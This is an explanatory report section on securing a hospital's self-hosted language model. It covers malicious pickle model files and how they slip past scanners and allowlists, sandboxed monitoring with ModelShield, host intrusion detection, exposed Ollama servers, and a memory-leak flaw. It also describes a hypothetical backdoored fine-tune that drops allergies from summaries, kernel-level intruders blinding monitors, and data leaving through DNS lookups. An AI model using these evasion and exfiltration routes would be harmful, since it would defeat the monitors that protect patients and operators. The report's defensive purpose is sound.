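Newer evidence is more reassuring. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) tested the GGUF parser by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of slightly damaged inputs to see whether any break it. In 24 hours and more than 12 million runs, the parser never crashed and accepted no malformed file. The result covers only the code paths those inputs reached, and it doesn't extend to other runtimes or later versions of the same one. Installing updates promptly and running the runtime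 under a restricted account limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has found yet.

### Scanners that search for forbidden functions

Organisations that must use a pickle file often scan it first. A static scanner reads the file's instructions without running them, lists the functions they name and checks these against a denylist of dangerous functions. This takes a few seconds and catches careless attacks.

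A denylist identifies functions by name, but many functions with different names can have the same effect. Python's standard library and the common AI libraries contain functions that internally run a command or evaluate code, often for testing or debugging. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for such functions and found 133. The best scanner they tested missed 89% of them.

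Packaging can also hide code from scanners. AI libraries accept models in several archive and compression formats, partly to support old files, and a scanner that cannot unpack a file the way the library does will miss the instructions inside. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which five widely used libraries end up loading a pickle, and existing scanners missed 19 of them completely. They also built files that made a scanner stop with an error while the library still loaded the model. A reviewer should therefore treat a scan that ends in an error or reports an unsupported format as a failed check.

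Scanner developers have since closed some of these gaps. The ModelShield study below describes a 2026 test in which the scanner Fickling recognised all 15 substitute functions tested, and ModelAudit recognised 14. Of 10 unusual loading routes, mostly forms of compression, the best static scanner caught only five.

Longer lists of forbidden functions also produce more false alarms, because harmless models use many of the same functions. Hugging Face's scanner warned about a model with more than a million downloads that finds names in English text. Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that it was harmless. Few users could do that, yet they have to decide for themselves whenever a function is on neither the scanner's forbidden list nor its approved list.

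### Loaders that permit only approved functions

A loader with an allowlist refuses every function that is not on the list, so an attacker gains nothing by finding a dangerous function that nobody has thought to forbid. PyTorch has included such a loader since 2022 and has used it by default since November 2024. Its list is short, and many harmless models need functions that are not on it. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that the loader would reject. Some libraries therefore switch the protection off for their users.

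PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It reads the library's source code, starting with the definition of the model that the user expects to load. It finds the types of all the model's parts, then the parts of those parts, and records which functions Python needs to rebuild them. Generating this policy takes a median of 14 seconds. During loading, PickleBall puts a harmless placeholder wherever the file names something outside the policy, and stops with an error if anything tries to use the placeholder. A benign model can therefore still load if it contains an unused reference to something outside the policy.

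Researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. It blocked all the malicious files and loaded 201 of the harmless models correctly, but failed on the other 51 (20%). PyTorch's loader also blocked all the malicious files but loaded only 157 of the harmless models.

The 20% failure rate is an average over 16 libraries with very different results. Every model from 11 of them loaded, while 44 of the 51 failures came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Most of those 44 failed because the files refer to the same component by inconsistent names. A hospital might see almost no failures when using PickleBall for text models but find it unusable for certain image models.

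Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine approved functions to cause harm, although they know of no such attack on a model. An allowlist also assumes that an approved name still refers to the original function. *ShadowPickle*, by Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), showed that this assumption can fail. In the most effective variant of its attack, the attacker persuades the user to install an extra Python package, which replaces a trusted component with an altered one of the same name. The model file then refers only to a component on the approved list.

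PyTorch's loader stopped 39 of 1,000 malicious files in one variant. It stopped every file in the other two variants, which use unapproved names and work only if the user has switched the loader off. The static scanners PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the 3,000 malicious files in the three variants. Fickling caught all 3,000, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. ModelTracer, which runs the model and watches for certain system calls, did best. It caught 2,681 malicious files and raised no false alarms.

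The attack fails if the user doesn't install the package. Pradhan and colleagues recommend scanning the lists of required packages that accompany models, and improved two of the tools by adding a check for tampering with the Python installation. An organisation can go further and install only packages its own staff have chosen, on a machine they built before the model arrived.

### Running the model and watching what it does

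Malicious code in a model file must make system calls to access files or the network, however an attacker disguises it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which loads each model in isolation, runs it on synthetic input and records its system calls with eBPF, the Linux facility for observing the kernel.

The difficulty is that honest software also makes thousands of system calls when it loads a model. It opens files, reads details of the processor and starts other processes. ModelShield therefore ties each call to the model operation that caused it, in four steps:

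1. It wraps the library functions that load and run models. When one of them starts, the wrapper writes an identifier for that operation into a table that the kernel can read, under the number of the current thread (a strand of work within a program).
2. At every system call, a small eBPF program looks up the thread's number in the table and attaches the identifier to the record of the call.
3. If the thread starts another thread or process, the new one inherits the identifier, so that a command launched by the model stays linked to it.
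4. ModelShield compares the resulting sequence of calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour, separately for loading and for running the model.

A pattern is a series of steps that must belong together. One pattern for stolen credentials matches when a program opens a file of secret keys, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends roughly as many bytes as it read, allowing for encoding. Reading the key file alone does not trigger an alarm, which reduces false alarms but misses a program that reads a secret and does nothing further during the test.

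Ali and Case tested ModelShield on the same 84 malicious and 252 harmless files as PickleBall. It raised no false alarms but caught only 47 malicious files. The 37 misses had several causes:

- 23 files ran without doing anything harmful. Sixteen of them only printed text.
- Nine could not run in the test environment. Five needed packages that were absent, and four were for Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux.
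- Four were defective or referred to a missing file.
- One contained no malicious code and was in the set by mistake.

After the researchers installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught five more files, for a total of 52. They stress that it flagged every malicious pattern it observed. That is a fair defence of the patterns, but a file that passes because the test machine lacks a package can still attack a user whose machine has it. ModelShield also caught all 29 published methods of evading scanners that it was tested on, including the 15 substitute functions and 10 loading routes, because disguising a command does not change the system calls it makes.

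Ali and Case then scanned 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. The table shows these results alongside those from the smaller test set. The figures for PyTorch's loader and ModelTracer on that set come from Kellas and colleagues, and the others from Ali and Case.

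| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files rejected, of 252 | Share caught of the 41 models ModelShield found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | static scan | 75 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | static scan | 79 | 16 | 56% |
| Fickling | static scan | 2 | 252 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | static scan | 82 | 91 | 93% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | allowlist | 84 | 95 | not tested |
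| PickleBall | allowlist | 84 | 51 | not tested |
| ModelTracer | runs the model | 44 | 0 | not tested |
| ModelShield | runs the model | 47 | 0 | 100% by definition |

The last column favours ModelShield, since it includes only models that ModelShield had found. Fickling's scores differ so much between columns because it could not read PyTorch's archive format, which is common in the smaller set.

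Most of the 41 seem to have been made by people testing scanners. At least 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and 35 had no recorded downloads. Ali and Case classify two as real malware. One was presented as a language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10 kilobytes. Loading it gave an outsider control of a command line on the user's machine. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. Comparing the file's size with the model's expected size would have exposed it. The second collected information about the machine and sent it out over an encrypted connection.

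ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model and finishes 90% within 35.5 seconds, and one installation can check almost 4,900 models a day. The researchers kept it running on Hugging Face until August 19, 2026. It scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including two that the researchers classify as real malware. One of the two had been downloaded 126 times when ModelShield flagged it, within an hour of its upload.

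The method can detect only what the model does during the test. Code that waits for a certain input, a certain machine or a later date may not run, and a file that crashes the parser may leave no recognisable trace. The list of patterns is also incomplete. Ali and Case had GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, review the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed, and it found one that ran a hidden command. They added a pattern for it, bringing the total to 195. GPT-5.5 also confidently flagged a harmless model as malicious.

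The study does not cover the hospital's own file. The supported formats do not include GGUF, and the researchers limited files to 5 gigabytes, while the volunteer's copy is 12 gigabytes. ModelShield would be more useful for the pickle files that accompany fine-tunes, or for the small specialist models that hospitals use for images and laboratory data.

### What an alarm is worth

In the earlier example about one model in 100 had a backdoor, and 15% of the flagged models were bad. Ali and Case found malicious models to be far rarer than that on public sites, so the share of real alarms falls even for a more accurate detector. Suppose one catches every malicious model and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among the 145,000 models, it would flag all 41 malicious ones and about 1,450 of the 144,959 others. The share of its alarms that are real would be

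41 / (41 + 1,450) ≈ 2.7%.

If only the two models that Ali and Case call real malware count as malicious, about one alarm in 700 would be real. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.028%, or one harmless model in 3,500, for half of all alarms to be real.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but that sample is too small to show that its false alarm rate is 0.028% or less. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless files would have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 252. Showing a rate of 0.028% or less with 95% confidence would take about 10,600 harmless files without a false alarm.

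Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models and combined their alarms. The scanners flagged 565 models, and a manual check found that eight of them (1.4%) were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Two of the other three crashed the library before their code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further. The count of 41 malicious models is a minimum, because ModelShield can miss some and the researchers checked only these 10,000 by other means.

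Those figures matter most to a company that runs a model-sharing site and has to investigate every alarm. The hospital has only a handful of files, so it can examine every alarm, even one that is probably false. ModelShield missed three malicious models among the 10,000, so a model that passes it still has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of being malicious. That estimate is for an ordinary upload by a stranger, and most of the malicious uploads in the study were tests. A survey of public uploads cannot measure the chance that someone has prepared a file for one particular hospital, using code that stays inactive until it reaches that hospital's network.

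## Host-based intrusion detection on the inference server

Code that stays inactive during a scan can still run weeks later on the server that handles real patient letters. To catch it there, a reviewer needs a record of what the server does each day. Host-based intrusion detection software keeps this record on the server itself and raises an alert when an entry looks like part of an attack. It covers the runtime, the operating system and the administrators' accounts for as long as the server runs, whereas ModelShield watches only a model file for a few seconds in a test environment.

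### What the monitor records

Suppose the hospital group serves its model with Ollama. A monitor on that server would collect six kinds of evidence:

- hashes of files that rarely change, such as the 12-gigabyte weights file, the runtime program and the system settings
- process launches, with the full command and the program that gave it
- opened files, and whether the program read or changed them
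- network connections in both directions
- privilege changes, for example when an ordinary account gains administrator rights
- the logs that the runtime and the operating system write for themselves

Hashing the weights file takes a modern server less than a minute, so staff could schedule it every night. An intruder could still swap the file after one check and restore the original before the next, so the monitor also needs to record every program that opens the file for writing.

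The runtime's log is the only one of the six that describes requests to the model. On most Linux servers it goes to the system journal, according to Ollama's *Troubleshooting* page. Each entry gives the caller's address, the function requested, the result and the time taken, but not the text of the prompt or response. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, notes that recent versions of Ollama no longer log this text, for privacy and security reasons. An organisation that wants it has to record it in the application that calls the model.

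The hospital has reason to leave the text out, because a log of prompts would be a second store of patient letters that needs the same protection as the first. But without the text, nobody could check after an incident which letters received a bad summary.

### Known attacks and departures from routine

A monitor can compare its records with signatures of known attacks, such as the hash of a malicious program or a command that intruders often type. This method raises few false alarms but detects only attacks that someone has already seen and described.

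The alternative is a baseline, a description of the machine's normal behaviour. The monitor raises an alert for anything outside it, including new kinds of attack. Baselines work badly on an office computer, where people install programs, open attachments and visit new websites all day.

An inference server has a much narrower routine. On the hospital's server, Ollama starts with the machine, reads its settings, loads the weights, opens the graphics driver and waits for requests on port 11434. It normally starts one copy of itself for each loaded model. The summarising application sends a letter, the graphics card runs the model, and the summary goes back over the same connection. None of this needs a command line, a compiler, a password file or a connection to an unfamiliar computer.

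The narrow routine matters because the monitor records so many events. If it records 500,000 a day and a general anomaly detector wrongly flags 0.01% of them, the hospital's two server staff get 50 false alarms a day. A rule that fires only when the runtime starts an unfamiliar program might not fire for months, so they could investigate every alert.

If a malicious file contacts its owner's server while the staff are recording the baseline, that connection will be recorded as normal behaviour. The staff should therefore record the baseline with a runtime they have verified, before the downloaded model arrives, and then require a reason for anything the model adds to it. Updates cause a similar problem, because a new version of Ollama may open new files and tired staff may approve every change at once. Repeating the recording in a test environment after each update gives them a short list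 of differences to read.

Other runtimes need a longer baseline. Sessionize's *AI Runtime Integrity*, the summary of a conference talk, lists what a vLLM or SGLang installation may load: weights, tokenizers, adapters (small files of extra weights that modify a model), Python packages, shared libraries, NVIDIA CUDA components, and kernel driver modules. The talk presents a prototype that uses eBPF to watch for unauthorised changes to several of these.

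For the hospital, a short list covers most of what could go wrong with the runtime:

| Event to watch | Normal on the hospital's server | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| A program writes to the model folder | Only during a planned change of model | Someone replaces the weights or the chat template |
| Startup settings or environment variables change | Only during planned maintenance | Someone makes the runtime load a different model or library |
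| A debugger attaches to the runtime | Never | Someone reads prompts from memory or alters the weights there |
| The runtime starts another program | Only copies of itself | A malicious file runs commands |
| The runtime opens a new outbound connection | Never | Data leaves, or an intruder fetches more software |
| The runtime's account gains administrator rights | Never | An intruder is taking over the machine |
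| A new module loads into the kernel | Only at startup or with a driver update | An intruder is hiding from the monitor |

Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts. `OLLAMA_MODELS` sets the folder Ollama loads models from, so changing it can substitute another model without touching the original file. `LD_PRELOAD` makes Linux load a chosen library before a program's other libraries, which lets an attacker replace functions inside a runtime whose file still has the correct hash. On a server, these variables usually come from a service configuration file, which the monitor can hash and watch.

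On Linux, a debugger can read and change the memory of a running program. An intruder with enough rights could use one to alter the model's weights after they are loaded. The copy on disk would stay intact, so its nightly hash would still match. To detect the change, the monitor would have to catch the system call that attached the debugger.

Ollama states that it does not see prompts when the model runs locally, but it also offers optional cloud-hosted models and web search. An administrator can turn both off with one setting. The hospital's own web search runs in its summarising application, so the rule against outbound connections can apply to the runtime alone.

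### Tools for watching a model server

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, publishes a detection rule called *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*. Every five minutes, the rule looks for connections that a program named Ollama has accepted on port 11434, ignoring those from private network addresses. It would alert the hospital if someone on the internet reached the model. It would not detect an intruder who had taken over a ward computer, because the request would come from a private address.

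Elastic's *Ollama DNS Query to Untrusted Domain* rule lists the domains that Ollama normally looks up, including its own site, GitHub and Cloudflare's storage service, and alerts on any other. Anyone can put files on GitHub or rent storage from Cloudflare, so a lookup of a listed domain does not prove that the destination is harmless. The rule also misses programs that connect directly to an IP address, because they make no DNS lookup.

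Another rule, Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025), alerts when an AI program accesses stored passwords, keys or shell settings. On Linux, it receives an event when a program creates such a file but not when one reads it, so it would miss a runtime reading the server's access keys. The rule also identifies AI programs by name, and its list includes Ollama and llama.cpp's server but not vLLM, which usually runs under the name of the Python interpreter. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* alerts when an unusual process changes the configuration files of AI tools such as Ollama, but it covers only macOS and Windows.

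Vector Institute's *vigil*, an open-source tool from a Canadian AI research institute, can block actions as well as report them. It uses eBPF to watch the runtime open files, make connections, start programs and map files into memory. A background program compares each event with a profile of expected behaviour and logs the decision. Other small programs at the kernel's security checkpoints refuse forbidden requests, so the runtime receives an error instead of a file or a connection. Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents* lists a finished deny-by-default profile for Ollama but marks those for vLLM and llama.cpp as "coming soon".

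According to vigil's published description, its kernel programs check lists of blocked paths and blocked IPv4 addresses. If the background program adds a new address only after seeing the first connection attempt, that attempt might succeed. An IPv6 connection might bypass the list. The staff can test both cases by attempting a few forbidden connections. They should also verify vigil as they would any other download, since the recommended installation command fetches a script from the internet and runs it with administrator rights.

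Events often make sense only when the monitor can connect them. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built a tracker for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools. It marks the agent's process and then spreads the mark by four rules:

1. A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
2. A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
3. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
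4. When a marked process ends, the process that started it becomes marked.

In the hospital, the record search might write a patient's letter to a temporary file, which a nightly backup program then copies to another machine. The file is the only link between the search and the backup. A log inside the application would end when the file was written, but the marks would connect the search to the backup.

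Cui and colleagues tested a similar chain, in which an agent's script wrote a file, a second program renamed it and an unrelated program later read it. They ran the chain 30 times with each of two versions of the tracker on each of two kinds of processor, and the tracker reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs. Because they had prepared the chain in advance, the result shows that tracking is dependable but does not measure what share of real attacks it would catch. The tracker added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time of a workload that starts processes and handles files in rapid bursts. An inference server does far less of this work, so it would probably slow down less.

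The fourth rule applies even if no data passed between the two processes, so marks can spread to unaffected programs. The tracker also misses files that a program maps into memory instead of reading with ordinary system calls, and llama.cpp usually loads weights by mapping them.

Splunk's add-on for Ollama works from the runtime's logs. One of its sample searches flags any caller that sends more than 120 requests in five minutes, which might indicate someone probing the server. Another looks for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, on the theory that such prompts take longer to answer. It triggers when more than 170 requests within ten minutes each take over 30 seconds, which means an average of eight or nine must have been running at once. A single malicious prompt would not trigger it, but heavy legitimate use, such as drafting many long letters, could. The search also assigns its highest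 severity to anything above 50 such requests, so it marks every alert "critical". Splunk says organisations will have to adjust the searches as they learn their own patterns of use.

The benchmark *HIDBench* (May 2026) tests whether language models can find attacks in records of which processes touched which files and connections, drawn from three public datasets. The models' accuracy fell substantially as harmless background activity increased. On the harder data, some models failed to report attacks, while others flagged too much activity. *HIDBench* concludes that current models are better suited to sorting and investigating alerts than to primary detection. For the hospital, that could mean using a second self-hosted model to summarise each alert for the two staff, while fixed rules decide what triggers an alert.

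### Servers that anyone can reach

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from programs on its own machine. The hospital has to change one setting so that ward computers can reach the model. If the firewall also allows it, the same change exposes the server to the internet, and Ollama does not require a password.

*Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security firm SentinelOne, reports a 293-day search for Ollama servers reachable from the internet. SentinelLABS ran the search with Censys, a company that scans the internet, and recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once. About 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all observations.

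The larger figure is therefore a total over nearly ten months, and far fewer servers may have been reachable on any one day. More than half of the hosts were in telecom networks, where home IP addresses often change, so one machine may be counted several times. Other estimates vary widely. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from a data-security company, gives a figure of about 300,000 exposed servers without explaining its source. Splunk cites a study by Cisco's Talos group that found 1,100.

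Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS describes these servers as able to execute code and reach other systems, and considers the combination of tools, exposure and missing passwords the most serious risk it found. But advertising tool calling shows only that a model can write requests for tools. The scan could not measure from outside whether any software carries out those requests, so the share of servers through which a stranger could do real damage is unknown, and probably smaller than 48%.

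The survey also found the same compressed 4-bit format on 48% of the hosts. A flaw in how a runtime handles that format could affect a large share of them at once.

These figures cover servers left open to the internet, including many in private homes. They are weak evidence of how well hospitals or companies protect their servers, because a server behind a working firewall never appears in such a scan. The hospital can test its own server by trying to reach port 11434 from an outside connection. Cyera also suggests looking up an organisation's own addresses in Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

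### A payload that starts a shell

A pickle file stored with the medical fine-tune can contain a command that runs when someone loads the file. If a staff member loads it on the server, the command could open a shell (a program that accepts typed instructions) and connect it to an outside computer.

Within a second or so, the monitor records the Python process opening the pickle file and starting a shell, which then connects to an address the server has never contacted. Each record includes the time, account and process number. A signature may match the shell command, and both the new program and the connection depart from the baseline. A tool with blocking rules could stop the shell from starting. The records would give staff enough detail to identify the file, isolate the server and replace any keys the account could read.

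A more careful attacker would avoid the shell. Python code can read files and open connections from inside the process that loaded it, so there is no suspicious process launch to detect. The monitor then relies on its records of opened files and outbound connections, which are harder to judge because the process opens many files in normal operation.

### A flaw that leaks memory through the normal port

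Security flaws in the runtime can expose data without any malicious program on the server. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail* describes such a flaw in Ollama before version 0.17.1. A GGUF file lists the size of each block of weights it contains, and Ollama did not check those sizes against the actual data when it compressed an uploaded model. If a listed size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the data into adjacent memory and saved the result as part of the new model. That memory could hold other users' conversations, system prompts and access keys.

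Cyera's researchers, who found the flaw, exploited it with three requests. The attacker uploads the false file, has Ollama create a model from it, and has Ollama push the model to a server the attacker controls. Ollama has a built-in function for each step, and none requires a password. Cyera states that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, but according to the vulnerability record and Ollama's own documentation, it listens only on the local machine. The hospital's server would be open to the attack in either case, because ward computers need to reach it.

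Suppose the attacker controls a computer on a ward. The three requests arrive on port 11434, the same port that receives all the day's letters. Elastic's rule on external callers does not fire because the address is private, and Splunk's search for request surges would need more than 120 requests. Ollama does not start another program. The leak itself produces no system call that would reveal it, because a process can read its own memory without making one.

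The steps around the leak are easier to notice. Ollama writes a new file to the model folder outside any planned change, then opens an outbound connection to a new address. Its log shows requests to create and push a model, which the summarising application never makes. A monitor that only counts connections would probably miss these steps. One that follows the list for the hospital's server would raise at least two alerts, although the second might come after the data had left.

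The rule about outbound connections would have worked on the first day, but signatures would have arrived late. Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on February 2, 2026, and Ollama shared a proposed fix on February 25. The flaw received its public catalogue number on May 1, nine weeks later. Cyera had warned Ollama that users would not know the update was urgent if the release didn't call it a security fix. During those weeks, a hospital that updated only for announced vulnerabilities had no particular reason to hurry, and its signature lists had no entry for the attack.

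Some flaws can leak data while leaving little evidence on the server. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, sent pieces of a server's memory back to the attacker inside ordinary replies. A similar flaw in a model runtime would produce no new file or outbound connection, so the monitor would show only a request and a reply on the usual port.

### A false summary

Suppose the small company planted a trigger in its medical fine-tune, so that the model leaves the patient's allergies out of its summary when a letter mentions a certain drug. The application connects to port 11434 and sends the letter, the runtime passes it to the graphics card, and the summary returns over the same connection. Every file has its correct hash and no new program starts.

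An honest summary of the same letter would leave almost the same record. It might be 15 tokens longer, so the runtime might send a few more pieces of text and take a fraction of a second longer. Ordinary letters differ by far more than that, so no threshold on length or time could distinguish the honest summary from the dishonest one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, explain that faults in conventional software usually have explicit symptoms, while failures of a language model tend to depend on context and are hard to measure in any standard way. They propose recording the content that passes through an application, including prompts, retrieved documents and tool results, and checking it for signs of attack. Their proposal covers attacks on a deployed system but not attacks during training, which is when someone would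 plant a trigger.

Having staff check a sample of summaries would not help much either. The hospital might process 20,000 letters a year, with the trigger in four of them. If staff compare one summary in 100 with its letter, the chance of checking at least one of the four is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%.

The host monitor cannot record the calculations on the graphics card. It can record the runtime opening the card's driver and reserving memory on the card at startup. After that, the runtime can place work in a queue that the card reads directly, without a system call for each calculation. The card does the calculations using its own memory and signals when it has finished. Administrators can still see how busy the card is and how much memory and power it uses. These figures would reveal a cryptocurrency miner that kept the card busy all night.

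Host-based intrusion detection would not reveal a false summary of a letter, and neither would a complete list of the graphics card's operations. For two letters of the same length, a typical model carries out the same multiplications in the same order, and only the numbers differ. A model that runs on the main processor without a graphics card is no easier to monitor, because arithmetic there needs no system calls either.

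### When the intruder controls the kernel

All the records described so far come from the kernel or from a program that depends on it. *ClawGuard* (2026) points out that host monitors assume an intact operating system. An intruder who gains control of the kernel can forge selected records and blind eBPF sensors. Cui and colleagues likewise state that their tracker relies on the privileged program that loads it and on a trustworthy kernel.

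An intruder usually reaches the kernel in stages. A flaw in the runtime gives the intruder control of the runtime's account, a second flaw gives administrator rights, and with those rights the intruder can load a module into the kernel. On a model server the graphics driver adds another route, because much of it runs inside the kernel and the runtime needs access to it. Running Ollama under an account with few rights makes the second stage harder, and the monitor may record each stage before the intruder reaches the kernel.

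Those early records survive only if they leave the machine immediately. vigil can send its log to a central system, where an intruder on the model server cannot edit what has already arrived. The records from before the takeover remain useful and may list the module that loaded. An intruder could fake anything the server reports afterwards, including the regular signal that the monitor is still running, so a quiet log is no longer evidence that nothing happened. If the staff suspect a takeover, they should examine the disk from another machine and rebuild the server from clean copies.

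*ClawGuard* proposes a monitor outside the computer that detects a hijacked AI agent from the hardware's electromagnetic signals. Few hospitals would install such equipment. A separate firewall is a simpler way to keep a record beyond the intruder's reach, because anything the server sends to the internet has to pass through it, whatever the server's own log shows.

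## Network isolation and air gaps

A firewall between the server and the internet can block traffic as well as record it. An organisation can isolate its model further, up to running it on a server with no network cable. Vendors use the term "air gap" loosely for several of these arrangements, so a reviewer has to find out which one a server has.

### Four degrees of isolation

NIST, the US standards institute, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and where any logical connection is "not automated", so data crosses only when a person moves it. The *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms* (2020) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, repeats the wording. Two networks are not air-gapped if a storage device switches itself between them every night, even if it never connects to both at once, because files still cross without anybody deciding to move them.

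The definition does not mention radio. In 2022 members of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on security rules, discussed adding the words "or wirelessly", according to the email *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022). A server with a working Wi-Fi card is not isolated. Switching Wi-Fi off in the settings is weak protection because an intruder with administrator rights can switch it on again, so the hospital group should remove the card.

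With an egress firewall, the server stays on the ordinary network, and a separate machine filters its outgoing connections. Data can still leave through any permitted destination, and a mistake in one rule can open another route.

A separate network segment also restricts who can reach the server. The hospital could run its summarising application on its own machine and let only that machine connect to Ollama on port 11434. Ward computers would connect only to the application, so an intruder on one of them could no longer send the three requests that exploited Ollama's memory leak. The firewall around the segment should also stop the model server from opening connections to other hospital machines, since any of them might have internet access.

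A data diode passes data in one direction only. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, so no software fault can make data flow backwards. An inward diode lets updates and letters in and nothing out. An outward diode lets logs reach a monitoring centre and stops outsiders from getting in, but it can also carry stolen data out. Neither suits a summarising service by itself, because letters have to go in and summaries have to come out.

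With full physical separation, no cable or radio link connects the server's network to any other. Staff either use the model at terminals on that network or carry files to it by hand. Only full physical separation meets NIST's definition of an air gap, and only if no automated process moves the files.

IBM's *What is an air gap?* uses the term more broadly, to cover physical, logical and cloud versions, and notes that the physical version is the most secure but takes much more effort to update and restore. Some products use the term even more loosely. Cloudera's *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations* tells customers to let the software connect through their firewall to Hugging Face, any address at the content network CloudFront, and an NVIDIA host whose name indicates that it collects telemetry. Such an installation has an egress firewall with a fairly broad allowlist.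 CloudFront carries files for anyone who pays for an account, so the rule would also allow connections to an attacker's site hosted there.

### Connections that runtimes make by design

Legitimate software makes many connections that an administrator never asked for. A reviewer who knows about these connections can switch them off before a test, and then any remaining traffic needs an explanation.

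| Software | Connection | What goes out | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Usage report at startup and every 10 minutes | Hardware, vLLM version, model architecture, selected settings | `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` |
| vLLM | Fetching images or audio from an address in a request | A request to whatever address the user supplied | `--allowed-media-domains` limits the addresses |
| Hugging Face library | Check for a newer copy of a model | Model name, plus the access token if the user has logged in | `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` |
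| Hugging Face library | Usage data | Depends on the library | `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` |
| Ollama on macOS and Windows | Download of its own updates | A request for the new version | Firewall rule |
| Ollama | Model download | Model name | Firewall rule |
| Ollama | Use of a cloud-hosted model | The full prompt | `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` |

vLLM collects usage statistics by default, as vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* explains. The example there, from version 0.4.0, is under a kilobyte long and lists such things as the processor, the graphics card and the type of model, but no prompts or replies. The current source code adds the values of certain environment variables. It also has a function through which other parts of the program can add data to every later report, so the list can grow again. The reviewer does not have to guess, because vLLM writes each report to a file on the server before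 sending it. If the sending fails, the program ignores the error unless an administrator has turned on debug logging. A blocked report therefore leaves nothing in the ordinary log, and an empty log is no sign that vLLM has stopped trying.

vLLM and many other programs fetch models with the Hugging Face library, which contacts the company's site to check for a newer version even if the model is already on disk. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* lists the settings that stop this. Setting `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` turns off usage reporting in both vLLM and the Hugging Face libraries, but the version check continues until the administrator also sets `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`.

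Ollama's cloud models are the connection most likely to surprise a hospital. A program can call one through the same local address it uses for a local model. In Ollama's own example, a request to port 11434 on localhost asks for `gpt-oss:120b-cloud`, and the computing happens on ollama.com. Once someone has signed in on the server, Ollama authenticates these requests automatically. If a staff member then entered a cloud model's name in the summarising application's settings, the server would send every letter to ollama.com, but the application's own connection would look the same as before.

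Ollama does not store or log these prompts, according to its *FAQ*, but a hospital that self-hosts to keep letters in-house would still have broken its own rule. Ollama's *Cloud* points users who want everything to stay on their own hardware to the setting that disables cloud features. After a restart, a reviewer can check the log for the line "Ollama cloud disabled: true", which should appear if the setting is active.

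Updaters bring in code as well as sending out requests. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, published an advisory on two flaws that Bartłomiej Dmitruk of striga.ai had reported to it. Ollama for Windows installed updates silently without checking their signatures, because the function that should have checked them always reported success. The second flaw let an attacker who controlled the update server's reply choose where on the disk to put the file, including the folder of programs that Windows starts at login. Such an attacker could combine the two flaws to run a program without the user noticing. Tests confirmed the flaws in versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 and did not cover others. The hospital's Linux server has no such automatic updater, but a doctor's Windows laptop with Ollama installed might.

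### Testing the isolation

To check whether a server is isolated, a reviewer should start by setting the firewall to block and log all traffic leaving the server, then permit a destination only if someone can give a reason for it. Starting with an open firewall and blocking whatever looks suspicious would miss any connection that looks ordinary.

The reviewer also needs a packet capture, a recording of all the traffic on the cable. It has to run on a different machine, usually one attached to a switch port that copies the server's traffic. An intruder who controls the server's kernel can hide packets from a recorder on the same machine. The capture should start before the runtime does. vLLM sends its longest report at startup, and a four-minute capture that began five minutes later would record no report.

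Before trusting an empty packet capture, the reviewer deliberately attempts one forbidden connection from the server. If the attempt is missing from either the capture or the firewall's log, the equipment is in the wrong place.

Before a program can connect to a site, it usually looks up the site's numerical address on a name server. The hospital's own name server passes unfamiliar names on to the internet, so a lookup can leave the building even if the firewall refuses every other connection from the model server. A malicious program can send data out by putting it in the names it looks up. At 100 characters of data per lookup, a 3-kilobyte letter would need 30 lookups. The capture should therefore include lookups, and an isolated server should use a name server that answers lookups only for the internal names it needs.

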